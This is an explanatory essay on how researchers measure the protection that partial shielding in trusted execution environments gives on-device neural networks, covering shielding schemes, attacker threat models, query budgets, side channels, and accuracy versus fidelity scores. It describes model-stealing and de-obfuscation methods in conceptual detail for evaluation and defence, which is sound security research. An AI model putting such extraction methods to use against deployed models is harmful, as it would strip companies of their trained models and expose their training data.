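# Measuring how much protection partial shielding gives a neural network

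## Partial shielding and the claim that has to be tested

Partial shielding is a way to keep a neural network secret on a device that someone else controls. A company ships a trained network inside a phone app or a camera and does not want the user to read it, so it runs part of the network inside a protected area of the processor and the rest on ordinary hardware. Researchers have proposed many rules for choosing which part to protect. They judge a rule by attacking a network divided that way and scoring what the attack recovers.

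A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers it receives, using stored numbers called weights, and passes the result on. Training sets the weights, so anyone who can read them all has the model. Running a network on the user's device keeps the user's data there, shortens the wait for an answer and works without a connection, but it also puts the weights on hardware the user controls. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security on phones, describes attackers who extract the model from an app by reverse engineering or by dumping the device's memory. Extraction often takes less effort than that. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study of mobile apps in which 41% of the models were stored unencrypted in the application package. Encryption helps only until the app runs, because the processor then needs the decrypted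 weights in memory.

### The protected area and its limits

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates so that neither the rest of the device nor its owner should be able to read its code and data. On Arm chips, a feature called TrustZone divides the system into a "Secure World" and a "Normal World". An extra address bit on each memory request shows which world the request comes from, and the hardware blocks Normal World requests for secure memory, even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. Intel's counterpart, SGX, sets aside protected regions called enclaves. Real TEEs have leaked secrets through side channels such as timing and memory access patterns, but the designers of shielding schemes usually exclude those attacks and assume that the TEE is secure.

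Networks are divided because a TEE cannot comfortably run a whole one, and the most obvious obstacle is memory. On the phone-class development board that Sun and colleagues used, trusted applications had 14 MB, while AlexNet, an old and fairly simple image classifier, takes up 242 MB. Intel enclaves of the same period had 128 MB, and a program that needs more has to keep encrypting data and moving it out to ordinary memory and back. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) reports that the smallest chips have only tens of kilobytes of secure memory and calls running a full network inside "generally infeasible".

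Speed is the other obstacle. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of partial-shielding schemes, cites slowdowns of up to 50 times for a network that runs entirely in a TEE. That figure comes from *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), which found that a desktop computer's graphics processor (GPU) processed at least 50 times as many inputs as an Intel enclave on the same machine in the same time. In their own desktop tests, Zhang and colleagues found the GPU roughly 37 to 76 times faster, depending on the network. These desktop results don't transfer directly to a phone. On the board that Sun and colleagues tested, the GPU sped networks up only about twofold, so memory is probably the tighter limit on such devices.

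A TEE also cannot simply use the GPU, which normally lies outside the protected area. According to *ASGARD* (2025), designs that keep the whole network inside TrustZone either run on the main processor alone or need substantial changes to the closed-source software that drives the accelerators. Moving a full inference program into the TEE also increases the amount of code that everyone has to trust, which raises the chance of a flaw that compromises the TEE itself.

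### Five ways to divide a network

Dividing a network is attractive because its linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results, do almost all of the work. In MobileNets, a family of networks for phones, Sun and colleagues attribute to linear layers about 95% of the parameters and 99% of the running time. The non-linear layers in between apply a simple fixed rule to each number. Tramèr and Boneh measured these layers at about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, an image classifier.

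Partial shielding means running some of a network inside a TEE and the rest outside it. The exposed part is the weights and computations outside the TEE, which the attacker can read. Zhang and colleagues reviewed fifteen designs that split networks between a TEE and a GPU, set aside five that did not fit their purpose, and sorted the other ten into five families. They illustrate the families with a four-layer network made of a convolution (Conv1), a ReLU, another convolution (Conv2) and another ReLU. A convolution is a linear layer that slides small grids of weights across an image. A ReLU is a non-linear layer that replaces negative numbers with zero and has no weights.

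| Family | Inside the TEE | Open to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Deep layers | Conv2, ReLU2 | Conv1, ReLU1 |
| Shallow layers | Conv1, ReLU1 | Conv2, ReLU2 |
| Largest weights | The largest weights of Conv1 and Conv2; both ReLUs | The remaining weights of Conv1 and Conv2 |
| Randomly chosen intermediate layers | ReLU1 and Conv2, as one possible draw | Conv1, ReLU2 |
| Non-linear layers, with obfuscated linear ones | Both ReLUs | Conv1 and Conv2, with disguised weights |

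*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) shields the deep layers, those nearest the output, because they reveal more about the training data. Early layers tend to learn general features, such as the ambient colours of an image, while deep layers learn features specific to the task, such as whose face the image shows.

*Serdab* (Elgamal and Nahrstedt, 2020) shields the early layers instead, and for a different reason. It aims to protect private inputs, such as security-camera footage that a homeowner sends to a cloud provider for analysis. The first layer's output still looks much like the original picture, and the fifth layer's output looks less like it, so *Serdab* keeps the early layers in the TEE until the resemblance has faded.

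Schemes in the third family split individual layers into shielded and exposed parts. Magnitude, the scheme that Zhang and colleagues test, shields the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, presumably because large weights affect the output most. *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) belongs to the fourth family. In its recommended setting, it shields a randomly chosen fifth of the layers and multiplies the exposed ones by a secret number to hide their true values.

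The last family, to which ShadowNet belongs, hands all the heavy linear work to the GPU but disguises the weights first. This is weight obfuscation: transforming the exposed weights with secrets that stay in the TEE, so that nobody can use them as they stand. For each small grid of weights w in a convolution, Sun and colleagues pick a random number λ and a random grid f, and expose only

ŵ = λw + f.

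Because convolution is linear, running the disguised weights on an input X gives

Conv(X, ŵ) = λ · Conv(X, w) + Conv(X, f).

The TEE subtracts the last term and divides by λ to get the result the true weights would have given. It also adds random masks to the values that pass between layers, so an attacker cannot work out w by comparing a layer's inputs with its outputs. On the phone-class board, the whole procedure increased the running time of four networks by 61% to 221%.

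### The claim of protection equal to full shielding

Schemes meant to protect the model claim that an attacker who reads the exposed part should do no better than one who sees only the outputs. In the strict version from Sun and colleagues, an attacker who controls the operating system and watches everything the GPU does should still learn only what the model's answers reveal and some facts about its architecture, such as the number and type of linear layers. Zhang and colleagues describe the same aim for the field as a whole, but add the condition that the model returns only its chosen answer, without probabilities.

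The claim refers to two extremes. With full shielding, which papers call the black-box baseline, the whole victim model (the private model that the scheme is meant to protect) runs in the TEE and the attacker sees only its outputs. With no shielding, the white-box baseline, the attacker can read every weight. If a scheme works as claimed, attack scores should be close to those for full shielding, however many weights are exposed.

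Even when a model is fully shielded, an attacker can send it inputs, record its answers, and train another network to imitate them. Zhang and colleagues note that such attacks usually take tens of thousands of queries and yield inaccurate copies, whereas an attacker with the weights needs hardly any queries. The claim for partial shielding is therefore only that stealing a partly shielded model is as hard as stealing a fully shielded one.

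Some designs in the five families never made this claim, which matters when reading their scores. Elgamal and Nahrstedt aim to protect the user's video from the cloud provider and do not consider theft of the model by the user. Mo and colleagues speak of model privacy in general terms, but the attack they ran tries to identify training data, and they showed only that shielding the output layer alone reduces that attack to a random guess. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless hold both designs to the common standard, which is reasonable if the question is whether the division protects a model. A poor score on that standard does not show that Elgamal and Nahrstedt failed to protect the user's video.

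Two harms can follow when the protection fails, and researchers measure them separately. The first is model theft, in which the attacker obtains a substitute that does the same task as the original, and the company loses what it spent on collecting data, labelling it and tuning the network. The second is leakage of training data, which researchers usually test with membership inference, meaning deciding whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model on its own patients, learning that a person's scan was in the set reveals that the person was a patient there. A scheme that limits one harm may not limit the other, since it might hide most traces of individual records and still expose enough weights for an attacker to make a usable copy.

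### Fine-tuning from a public model

Few companies train a network from scratch. They usually download a public model, a pretrained network that anyone can get, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on their own private data. Fine-tuning is cheaper than training from scratch and often gives better accuracy, because the public model has already learned to detect edges, textures and shapes. Zhang and colleagues prepared their test models this way. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 works, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) point to numerous public repositories of pretrained models for mobile use.

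Fine-tuning affects the attacker as much as the company. Suppose that a company fine-tunes the four-layer network and shields the deep layers. The attacker can read Conv1 off the device but not Conv2. However, he can download the public model from which the company probably started, which has a Conv2 of the right shape. Combining the victim's Conv1 with the public Conv2 gives him a complete network before he starts querying the victim model. A modest number of the victim model's outputs may then be enough to train away the remaining difference. An attacker who faces full shielding can download the same public model, so the additional advantage he gets from partial shielding is access to the exposed weights.

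How much those weights add depends on how far the private training has spread through the network. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of all five families to the company training the model on private data before deciding which part to hide. By then fine-tuning may have changed every layer, and the exposed layers carry private information along with the shielded ones. Their design, TEESlice, reverses this order. It leaves the public model unchanged, trains small additional pieces on the private data, and keeps those pieces in the TEE, so the exposed weights are ones anyone could have downloaded.

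### Why the tests carry the burden

Cryptographers usually support a claim of secrecy with a proof. For partial shielding that is rarely possible, and Slalom helps to show why. Tramèr and Boneh designed it to hide a user's input x from an untrusted GPU that computes a linear function f. The TEE adds a fresh random mask r, sends out x + r, receives f(x + r), and subtracts f(r), which it has computed beforehand. The security proof relies on the GPU seeing only numbers that look random. But Slalom does not try to hide the weights from the GPU. In a partly shielded network, the exposed weights are the real trained weights or disguised versions of them, and there is no formula for how much they reveal about the hidden weights or the training data.

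Sun and colleagues came closer to a proof than most. They show that, for an attacker who sees everything in the Normal World, all the original weights that could have produced the disguised ones are equally likely. The theorem does not establish how useful that uncertainty is, and it assumes the attacker had no prior reason to prefer one candidate to another. A public model gives the attacker such a reason, because the true weights probably lie near the public ones. Sun and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, the step from the theorem to the claim that matters, that stealing the model takes about as many queries as it would under full shielding.

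Sun and colleagues support the conjecture with an experiment on a small network with four convolutions. The simulated attacker copied the disguised weights into his own network, froze them, and trained the other layers. His network did worse than one whose frozen weights were random, so they conclude that the disguised weights contain nothing useful. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the weights were useless to an attacker who did not try to undo the disguise. *Amulet* (2025), a paper on a later shielding design, reports that such obfuscation schemes have serious security flaws.

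A successful attack shows that the exposed part leaks at least that much, but a failed one shows only that this attacker did not succeed with this knowledge and this many queries. Without a proof, the only evidence of a scheme's protection is the record of attacks tried on it, and low measured leakage may reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence.

The measured protection therefore depends heavily on how researchers choose and run the attacks. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), which examines attacks that copy image classifiers through their outputs, finds no well-established way of evaluating these attacks. It also finds no understanding of which current practices are wrong or insufficient, which it describes as the more serious problem. The same attacks supply the full-shielding end of the scale, so an evaluator who runs them badly gets the reference point wrong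 as well as the score.

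## What the attacker is assumed to know and to be able to do

An attack score depends on the attacker as well as on the defence. An attacker who can download the public model, or send ten times as many queries, will usually score higher against the same partly shielded network. Security researchers call a description of what the attacker knows, can do and wants a threat model, and a score for partial shielding means little without one.

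Researchers often don't state what they assume the attacker knows and can do. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk and colleagues collected 97 papers on copying the behaviour of machine learning models and examined the 47 that attack image classifiers. Only a small fraction of the 47 contain an explicit threat model, and in some of those the experiments do not match it. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore had to work out most of the assumptions from the experimental set-ups.

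They then grouped the papers by the attacker's knowledge, using four classes of data, three kinds of output, and whether the substitute has the same architecture (arrangement of layers) as the victim. This gives 24 combinations, and they regard two attacks as comparable only if both fall in the same one. The most common combination has at most 11 papers, less than a quarter of the total, and a quarter of the combinations have none. A designer who wants to test a defence against the strongest known attack therefore often can't tell from published numbers which attack that is.

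Most of those attackers can only query the model, as under full shielding. A test of partial shielding needs the same assumptions, plus one about the weights the attacker can read.

### Readable weights

Zhang and colleagues set up each scheme as its designers recommend and let the attacker read everything outside the TEE. With DarkneTZ, the TEE holds only the final classification layer, so the attacker can copy every other layer into the substitute. With Serdab, the TEE holds the first four layers. With Magnitude, the TEE holds 1% of the weights, and the attacker replaces them with weights from the public model.

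Hiding more weights generally lowers the attacker's score, but not at a predictable rate. Zhang and colleagues gradually moved more of AlexNet's deep layers into the TEE and measured the theft score at each step. The score fell to the full-shielding level when the TEE did about 39% of the computation on two image datasets, but only at 100% on two others.

The owner can also read the numbers that pass between the TEE and the GPU. The benchmark attack uses the exposed weights and the victim's answers but not these numbers, so it is probably weaker than what a determined owner could do whenever a scheme sends them undisguised. Suppose the TEE runs the first four layers and passes the result to the GPU undisguised. The owner can feed in any picture and record the fourth layer's whole output, which may be thousands of numbers. He could then train replacements for the shielded layers on those outputs,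 and each picture would give him far more information than a single class name.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, September 2026) studies weight obfuscation for large language models (LLMs) on users' devices. Its attacker can see and record the inputs that the TEE releases, the disguised weights, and the products that the GPU computes from them. The true weights and the corrected products stay in the TEE.

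They also let the attacker watch over a period of time. Some obfuscation schemes replace their secret numbers, or keys, every few rounds so that an attacker cannot accumulate observations made under one key. Of the seven schemes that Zhou and colleagues compare, LoRO, SOTER and ArrowCloak change their keys, while NNSplitter, Magnitude, TransLinkGuard and TSQP keep them fixed. New keys do not change the weights underneath, however. An attacker who saves each version ends up with several disguised copies of the same matrix. Zhou and colleagues write the copy from period t as

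W̃ₜ = (W + S + Lₜ) · Dₜ · Πₜ

where W holds the true weights. S alters a few scattered entries and stays the same throughout. The other three terms are new in each period: Lₜ adds a mask with a simple repeating structure, Dₜ rescales the columns, and Πₜ shuffles them. By comparing copies, the attacker can try to separate what stays constant from what changes, and the attack that Zhou and colleagues designed needs at least four copies that it can line up. A test that gives the attacker only one copy leaves out something that the owner of the device gets simply by waiting.

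### The architecture

To use the exposed weights, an attacker needs a network to put them in. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can infer the victim's architecture, or an equivalent one, from the exposed part and the model's answers. This is reasonable for partial shielding, since the exposed layers reveal their own shapes and the hidden layers have to fit between them.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the guess matters, but only against their own design, TEESlice. They call its unchanged public network the backbone and the private pieces in the TEE slices. The backbone is ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 main layers. The attacker's substitute had one of three architectures:

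- the complete TEESlice model, with the backbone and the slices, which is the benchmark's default assumption;
- the backbone alone, for an attacker who knows nothing about the slices;
- the original victim, meaning the network that the company would have shipped without TEESlice.

Zhang and colleagues call the third guess unrealistic, presumably because the original network never reaches the device, and include it only for comparison. They ran each guess on four datasets: CIFAR-10 (small pictures in 10 classes), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), STL10 (pictures in 10 classes) and UTKFace (faces that the benchmark sorts into four racial groups). The table averages substitute accuracy over the four datasets, where substitute accuracy is the share of test inputs that the substitute classifies correctly.

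| Original victim | Complete TEESlice model | Backbone alone | Original victim's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9% | 29.5% | 24.9% |
| ResNet18 | 30.9% | 31.9% | 27.4% |
| VGG16 | 30.5% | 32.3% | 27.5% |
| ResNet34 | 29.9% | 31.2% | 35.3% |
| VGG19 | 29.7% | 32.3% | 31.5% |

Attackers who knew more did not reliably produce a better copy. The attacker who knew only the backbone did slightly better on average than the one who also knew the slices. For AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, the original architecture gave the lowest score in seven of the 12 combinations of network and dataset and the highest in two.

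Zhang and colleagues suspect that these three originals have less capacity than the backbone, or roughly, less room to learn. Their results for ResNet34, a deeper relative of ResNet18, fit that explanation, since the original architecture gave the best score on all four datasets, although its lead on CIFAR-10 was only 0.02 percentage points.

But capacity cannot be the whole explanation. When the victim is ResNet18, the backbone and the original have the same architecture, yet the two guesses scored 25.6% and 17.3% on CIFAR-10 and 18.3% and 7.8% on CIFAR-100. Something else, perhaps chance variation between training runs, must cause those gaps, and most of the other gaps are no larger. The ResNet34 result is therefore suggestive at best. It is still a reason for evaluators to try more than one substitute, including one larger than the victim, because an attacker could do the same.

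The results probably do not carry over to the five older families. TEESlice exposes only public weights, so an attacker who guesses the wrong architecture loses little. If a scheme exposes privately trained weights, an attacker with the wrong architecture may be unable to use those weights.

### The public model

Zhang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both assume that the attacker finds the public model the company started from. In Zhou and colleagues' work, the attacker identifies it by fingerprinting, a set of techniques for recognising which known model another model came from. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the attacker picks a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture.

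The assumption that designers of shielding schemes have most often left out is that the attacker has a pretrained model or public data. According to Zhang and colleagues, the tests in the DarkneTZ and Magnitude papers used attackers who started from neither. In the wider literature on model theft, Oliynyk and colleagues describe pretrained models as an overlooked part of the attacker's knowledge. Only 18 of the 47 papers they examined make clear how the substitute model began. Nine trained it from scratch, seven started from pretrained weights, and two tried both. Only seven papers give this information for the victim model.

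Zhang and colleagues give the attacker the public model under both partial and full shielding. If the attacker had it only under partial shielding, the comparison would measure the value of the public model along with that of the exposed weights. If a company had trained its network from scratch, a public model would probably help the attacker much less, and the benchmark's scores would overstate the danger. Companies rarely train from scratch, so the benchmark's assumption seems the right default.

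### Four classes of data

The attacker also needs inputs to send to the victim. Oliynyk and colleagues sort these by how closely they resemble the victim's training data. Take a model that a hospital trained on its own chest X-rays:

- **Original data** come from the same distribution as the training data, such as other X-rays from the same hospital's collection.
- **Data from the same problem domain** share the subject but not the distribution, such as chest X-rays from a hospital in another country.
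- **Data from another domain** fit neither the subject nor the distribution, such as holiday photographs.
- **No data** means that the attacker has no real images for training the substitute and generates artificial ones.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. An evaluator might split a dataset in half, train the victim on one half and give the attacker the other. Some researchers, including Oliynyk and colleagues, call the attacker's half original data, while others reserve that term for the exact images used to train the victim and would class the attacker's half as data from the same problem domain. "No data" is also ambiguous, because some attacks of this kind rely on an image generator trained on real pictures. The attacker then benefits from real data without training the substitute on any of it.

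Data closer to the victim's training data generally produce a better copy from fewer queries. Attacks without real data usually need millions of queries, typically more than 100 for each image in the victim's training set. Oliynyk and colleagues found that attacks using data from the same problem domain had been studied least, although for image classifiers this may be the most realistic case. They also point out that testing a defence against a well-informed attacker is more useful because it shows the worst case. By that reasoning, evaluations of partial shielding should give the attacker original data, even if few real attackers would have any.

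For membership inference, Zhang and colleagues give the attacker data from the same dataset as the company's. They divide each dataset into four parts, two for the company's training and testing and two for the attacker, who uses his to learn to tell members from non-members. For model theft, they say only that the attacker collects inputs and has the victim label them. But they measure the amount of this data as a fraction of the victim's training set, which suggests that it also comes from the original dataset.

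### The query budget

The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker may have the victim label. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish it from the number of queries an attack needs. The budget is an external limit, such as a price or a monitoring system that cuts off suspicious users, while the number needed depends on when the substitute stops improving. Many papers confuse the two. Oliynyk and colleagues also recommend counting any victim-labelled validation data that attackers use to choose between versions of the substitute.

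Zhang and colleagues set the query budget at less than 1% of the training data, and Zhou and colleagues typically do the same. The number of queries this allows depends on the size of the dataset. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so the attacker gets fewer than 500 labels, or about five for each class. MNLI, a set of sentence pairs that Zhou and colleagues use to test language models, has about 393,000 examples, so 1% is nearly 4,000.

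Most of the 47 papers in the review allow far more queries. Their experiments most often use between 10,000 and 50,000, and most attacks with real images use between 0.01 and 1 query per training image. The 1% limit is at the bottom of that range. It may still be more realistic, since Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of deployed AI systems in which some allowed fewer than 1,000 queries, and some fewer than 100. Most did not let outsiders query them at all, although unlimited access was the second most common answer. A model on the attacker's own device may be easier to query than an online service, because an operator may not see the requests.

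Exposed weights matter more when the attacker has a small query budget. An attacker who has them starts with most of a working model, while an attacker facing full shielding has to learn the private task from a few hundred labels. With enough queries, the second attacker would do as well as the first, and a leaky scheme would look as good as full shielding. A test with few queries therefore reveals more about partial shielding, though Zhang and colleagues also varied the budget from 50 to 30,000 queries for TEESlice.

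The query budget an attacker needs also depends on how much of the model they want to copy. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker copied only some of an image classifier's classes and got a better copy of that part than of the whole with the same number of queries. A budget that looks too small to steal a whole product may therefore be enough to steal the feature a competitor wants.

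### Labels or probabilities

With label-only output, a classifier returns only its chosen class, not the probability it computed for each class. Oliynyk and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers built better substitute models from probabilities than from labels, and better ones still when the victim model also returned explanations of its answers. Membership inference attacks usually use probabilities too. Restricting output to labels therefore lowers the attacker's scores on both model stealing and membership inference.

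Zhang and colleagues defend the choice with a survey of Android apps and an earlier study of on-device models. For each of eight common tasks, they took the three most downloaded apps, using Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and checked by hand what each app returned. In all 24 cases, the app returned only the predicted label.

The survey names only 20 different apps, fewer than its number of entries, because three face-recognition apps appear under more than one task. Nine of the entries concern printed text, handwriting or speech, where a "label" is not a single class. An app that transcribes a page returns hundreds of characters or words, and the model chooses each of them from a fixed set. One query may then yield hundreds of labels, so a budget counted in queries understates what the attacker collects. The same applies to a language model that writes text. Zhang and colleagues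 tested a language model, BART, and Zhou and colleagues tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but both used classification tasks with one answer per input. Their scores do not show how well an app that generates text would resist attack.

The results also do not cover apps that display a score, such as a percentage next to the name of a plant or a person. The label-only assumption does not hold for these apps because the attacker sees some of the model's probabilities, so an evaluator would have to repeat the tests with probabilities.

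The attacker in these tests can read the device's memory as well as what the app displays. Zhang and colleagues assume that the probabilities are an intermediate result that the TEE can protect. That is true if the TEE runs the output layer, as in DarkneTZ. If a scheme shields only the first layers, as Serdab does, the final layers run on the GPU, and the attacker can read the probabilities there whatever the app displays. For such schemes, tests that give the attacker only labels probably understate the leakage.

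### Attacks the tests leave out

Zhang et al. and Zhou et al. exclude side channels, as do most designers of shielding schemes. Oliynyk et al. also exclude them, because an attacker who can measure power or timing has abilities that a query count does not capture. Other known attacks on TEEs use software to induce faults that make an Intel enclave compute wrongly.

Side channels can reveal a network's architecture even when the whole network is shielded. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues attacked networks running entirely inside Intel SGX by interrupting the enclave after nearly every processor instruction and timing each step. Different kinds of layer call different functions in the software, so the sequence of timings shows which layers the enclave is running. On randomly generated networks, the method recovered the architecture with 97.3%, 96.4% and 93.6% accuracy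 for three common software libraries. The attacker must control the operating system, run the model repeatedly and have a copy of the enclave's program, but needs no physical access or prior knowledge of the network.

These results support the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture, including that of the hidden layers. They also mean that full shielding on real hardware protects less than the full-shielding score indicates, because that score is for a TEE that leaks only its answers. Park and colleagues list an earlier attack that extracted weights from an Intel enclave by measuring power use, although it worked only on networks with ReLU layers, and Intel has since obscured the power readings. A similar attack on partial shielding would directly target the weights the scheme hides. Every measured score would then be too low, by an amount these tests cannot estimate.

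Excluding attacks on the TEE matters less for ranking the schemes, since a flaw in the TEE would affect all of them, though perhaps not equally. It matters most for a company deciding whether to ship a model at all. A score close to full shielding means that the exposed part gives an attacker little extra help, but not that the TEE itself is safe.

The assumed attacker also does not tamper with results. Zhou and colleagues call him "honest-but-curious", meaning that he records everything but lets the GPU return correct results. A device's owner could instead return false values and watch how the answers change. TEESlice defends against this. For a layer with weight matrix W, the TEE picks a secret random vector s and calculates W·s in advance. When the GPU returns a result y for an input h, the TEE checks that y·s equals h·(W·s), which takes much less work than repeating the multiplication.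 The benchmark's theft and membership attacks do not involve tampering, so their scores do not measure how much protection the check adds.

The table compares the assumptions in the two partial-shielding papers with those in the wider literature on model theft and in the side-channel attack.

| Assumption | Zhang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | 47 papers reviewed by Oliynyk and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
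|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable weights | Everything outside the TEE | Disguised weights, in several versions as keys change | Usually none | None |
| Architecture | Known, or an equivalent one | Known through the public model | Known in some papers, unknown in others | Unknown; the target of the attack |
| Public model | Available to the attacker | Identified by fingerprinting | Unclear in most papers | Not needed |
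| Attacker's data | Collected inputs labelled by the victim; data from the same dataset for membership inference | Task data labelled by the victim | All four classes | Inputs for running the model |
| Queries | Under 1% of the training data | Typically under 1% of the training data | From under 100 to several million | Repeated runs |
| Outputs | Labels only | Labels | Labels, probabilities or explanations | Not needed |
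| Side channels | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Instruction timings |
| Attacker's aim | A working copy, and membership of the training data | A copy within five percentage points of the victim's accuracy | A copy of the victim's behaviour | The victim's architecture |

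## Substitute accuracy and fidelity

After defining what the attacker knows and can do, the evaluator carries out the theft and scores the result. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues divides this into three phases, which apply to both model theft and leakage of training data.

### The three phases

In the first phase, the attacker sets the substitute's starting weights by copying every weight that the device exposes into the matching public model. ShadowNet disguises its weights, so the attacker first has to undo the disguise, using the public model as a guide. This is the only one of the three phases that needs manual work.

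In the second phase, the attacker sends inputs to the victim, records the class it returns for each, and trains the substitute on these pairs. Zhang and colleagues use the published code of an earlier attack, Knockoff Nets, for this. With m queried inputs, the training tries to minimise

L = −(1/m) · Σᵢ log p̂(f(xᵢ) | xᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the class that the victim chose for input xᵢ, and p̂(c | x) is the probability that the substitute gives to class c. The loss falls when the substitute puts more probability on the victim's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The substitute therefore picks up the victim's mistakes along with its skill.

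The evaluator can now score the substitute or use it for membership inference in the third phase. The victim returns only labels, but the attacker owns the substitute and can read its probabilities. A small classifier uses the substitute's probabilities for a record to predict whether that record was in the victim's training data. Zhang and colleagues trained separate victims for this test.

Against full shielding, the substitute starts as the unaltered public model. With no shielding, it can simply be the victim.

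Zhang and colleagues ran the theft test on five image classifiers: AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG16 and VGG19, a deeper version of VGG16. They fine-tuned each one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 and UTKFace, for a total of 20 victims. Each CIFAR dataset has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, and UTKFace has about 19,800 and 2,200. They report 13,000 training images per class for STL10, which can't be right because they also call it much smaller than CIFAR-10. The figure may be the total for all classes. The victims' test accuracy varies widely. ResNet18 reaches about 95% on CIFAR-10, while AlexNet reaches only about 56% on CIFAR-100.

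### Two ways to score a copy

Substitute accuracy compares the substitute with the correct answers. Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the substitute and the victim give the same answer, right or wrong. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* contains the usual formulas, in which Oliynyk and colleagues write xᵢ for the N test inputs, yᵢ for the correct answers, f for the victim and f̂ for the substitute:

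Accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1(f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ)

Fidelity = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1(f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ))

The term 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in parentheses is true and 0 if it is false, so each formula counts matches and divides by the number of inputs. The formulas differ only in what the substitute has to match.

Suppose that the test set has ten images and the victim is right on eight. Two attackers have each made a substitute.

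| Images | Victim | Substitute A | Substitute B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 3 to 7 | Right | Right | Right |
| 8 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 9 and 10 | Wrong | Same wrong answers as the victim | Right |
| **Accuracy** | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| **Fidelity** | | 90% | 60% |

Substitute A agrees with the victim on nine images, including both of the victim's errors, but classifies only seven correctly. Substitute B is as accurate as the victim but makes entirely different mistakes. B is therefore the more successful theft if we measure accuracy, and A is if we measure fidelity.

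Accuracy and fidelity limit each other. The two networks can differ in accuracy only through images on which they disagree, so fidelity is at most 100% minus the difference between their accuracies. If their accuracies add up to more than 100%, both networks must be right on at least the excess, which sets the minimum fidelity. For substitute A, where the accuracies are 80% and 70%, fidelity must lie between 50% and 90%. This range narrows as both networks become more accurate, so accuracy is least informative about copying when the victim is weak.

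AlexNet on CIFAR-100 is the clearest real case of the difference between accuracy and fidelity. With no shielding, the substitute's accuracy is 56.60% and the victim's is 56.46%, so the substitute's low accuracy doesn't indicate a poor copy. With these accuracies, fidelity could be anywhere from 13% to almost 100%. The measured value is 96.69%, which means the two networks disagree on about 331 of 10,000 test images. The victim makes roughly 4,350 mistakes, so the substitute must repeat at least 4,000 of them, choosing the same one of 99 wrong classes each time. Independent training would be very unlikely to produce so many identical mistakes.

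Ranking stolen models by accuracy can also misjudge which is the closer copy of its victim. When Zhang and colleagues attacked VGG16 on CIFAR-100 under DarkneTZ, their substitute reached 63.68% accuracy, seven points above the unshielded AlexNet copy, but it was the less faithful copy, with a fidelity of only 73.45%.

Whether an evaluator should prefer accuracy or fidelity depends on what the attacker wants. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes attackers who want to own a good model from attackers who copy a model to prepare a further attack on it. A competitor in the first group cares about accuracy and would prefer a substitute without the victim's errors. An attacker in the second group needs fidelity, because a copy that makes different errors is a poor guide to the victim's weaknesses or its training data.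 For a company asking how much of its model has leaked, fidelity is usually the more direct measure, because it compares the substitute's outputs with the model's rather than with the correct answers.

### Fidelity by scheme

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy in the main text of their paper and fidelity in an appendix. The table gives their fidelity scores averaged over the five networks, and the last column gives the lowest and highest of the 20 individual scores.

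| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | UTKFace | All | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shielding | 99.3% | 94.9% | 99.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% | 93.4%, 100.0% |
| ShadowNet | 97.8% | 94.0% | 85.9% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 37.7%, 100.0% |
| DarkneTZ | 89.5% | 71.8% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 87.6% | 52.5%, 97.4% |
| Serdab | 75.8% | 81.3% | 91.0% | 90.2% | 84.6% | 31.5%, 97.2% |
| SOTER | 88.9% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 39.9%, 94.9% |
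| Magnitude | 69.6% | 75.8% | 83.4% | 78.6% | 76.8% | 14.2%, 95.0% |
| TEESlice | 26.7% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 49.5% | 29.6% | 9.5%, 53.5% |
| Full shielding | 16.5% | 13.4% | 19.5% | 46.3% | 23.9% | 10.7%, 49.4% |

Under each of the five older schemes, the substitute's predictions match the victim's on at least three quarters of the test images on average, compared with a quarter under full shielding. Ranking the schemes by the substitute's accuracy gives almost the same order.

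Fidelity varies widely between networks, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, Magnitude holds fidelity to 14% when the victim is ResNet34, close to the 12% for full shielding, but fidelity is 91% when the victim is ResNet18. Magnitude exposes 99% of the weights in both cases, so the low score probably comes from a failed training run rather than good protection. Without ResNet34, Magnitude's average would be about 83%, no longer clearly different from SOTER's. ShadowNet's lowest score, 38% for AlexNet on STL10, looks like a similar failure, since the same attack copied AlexNet perfectly on both CIFAR datasets, and an attacker who gets such a result can train again.

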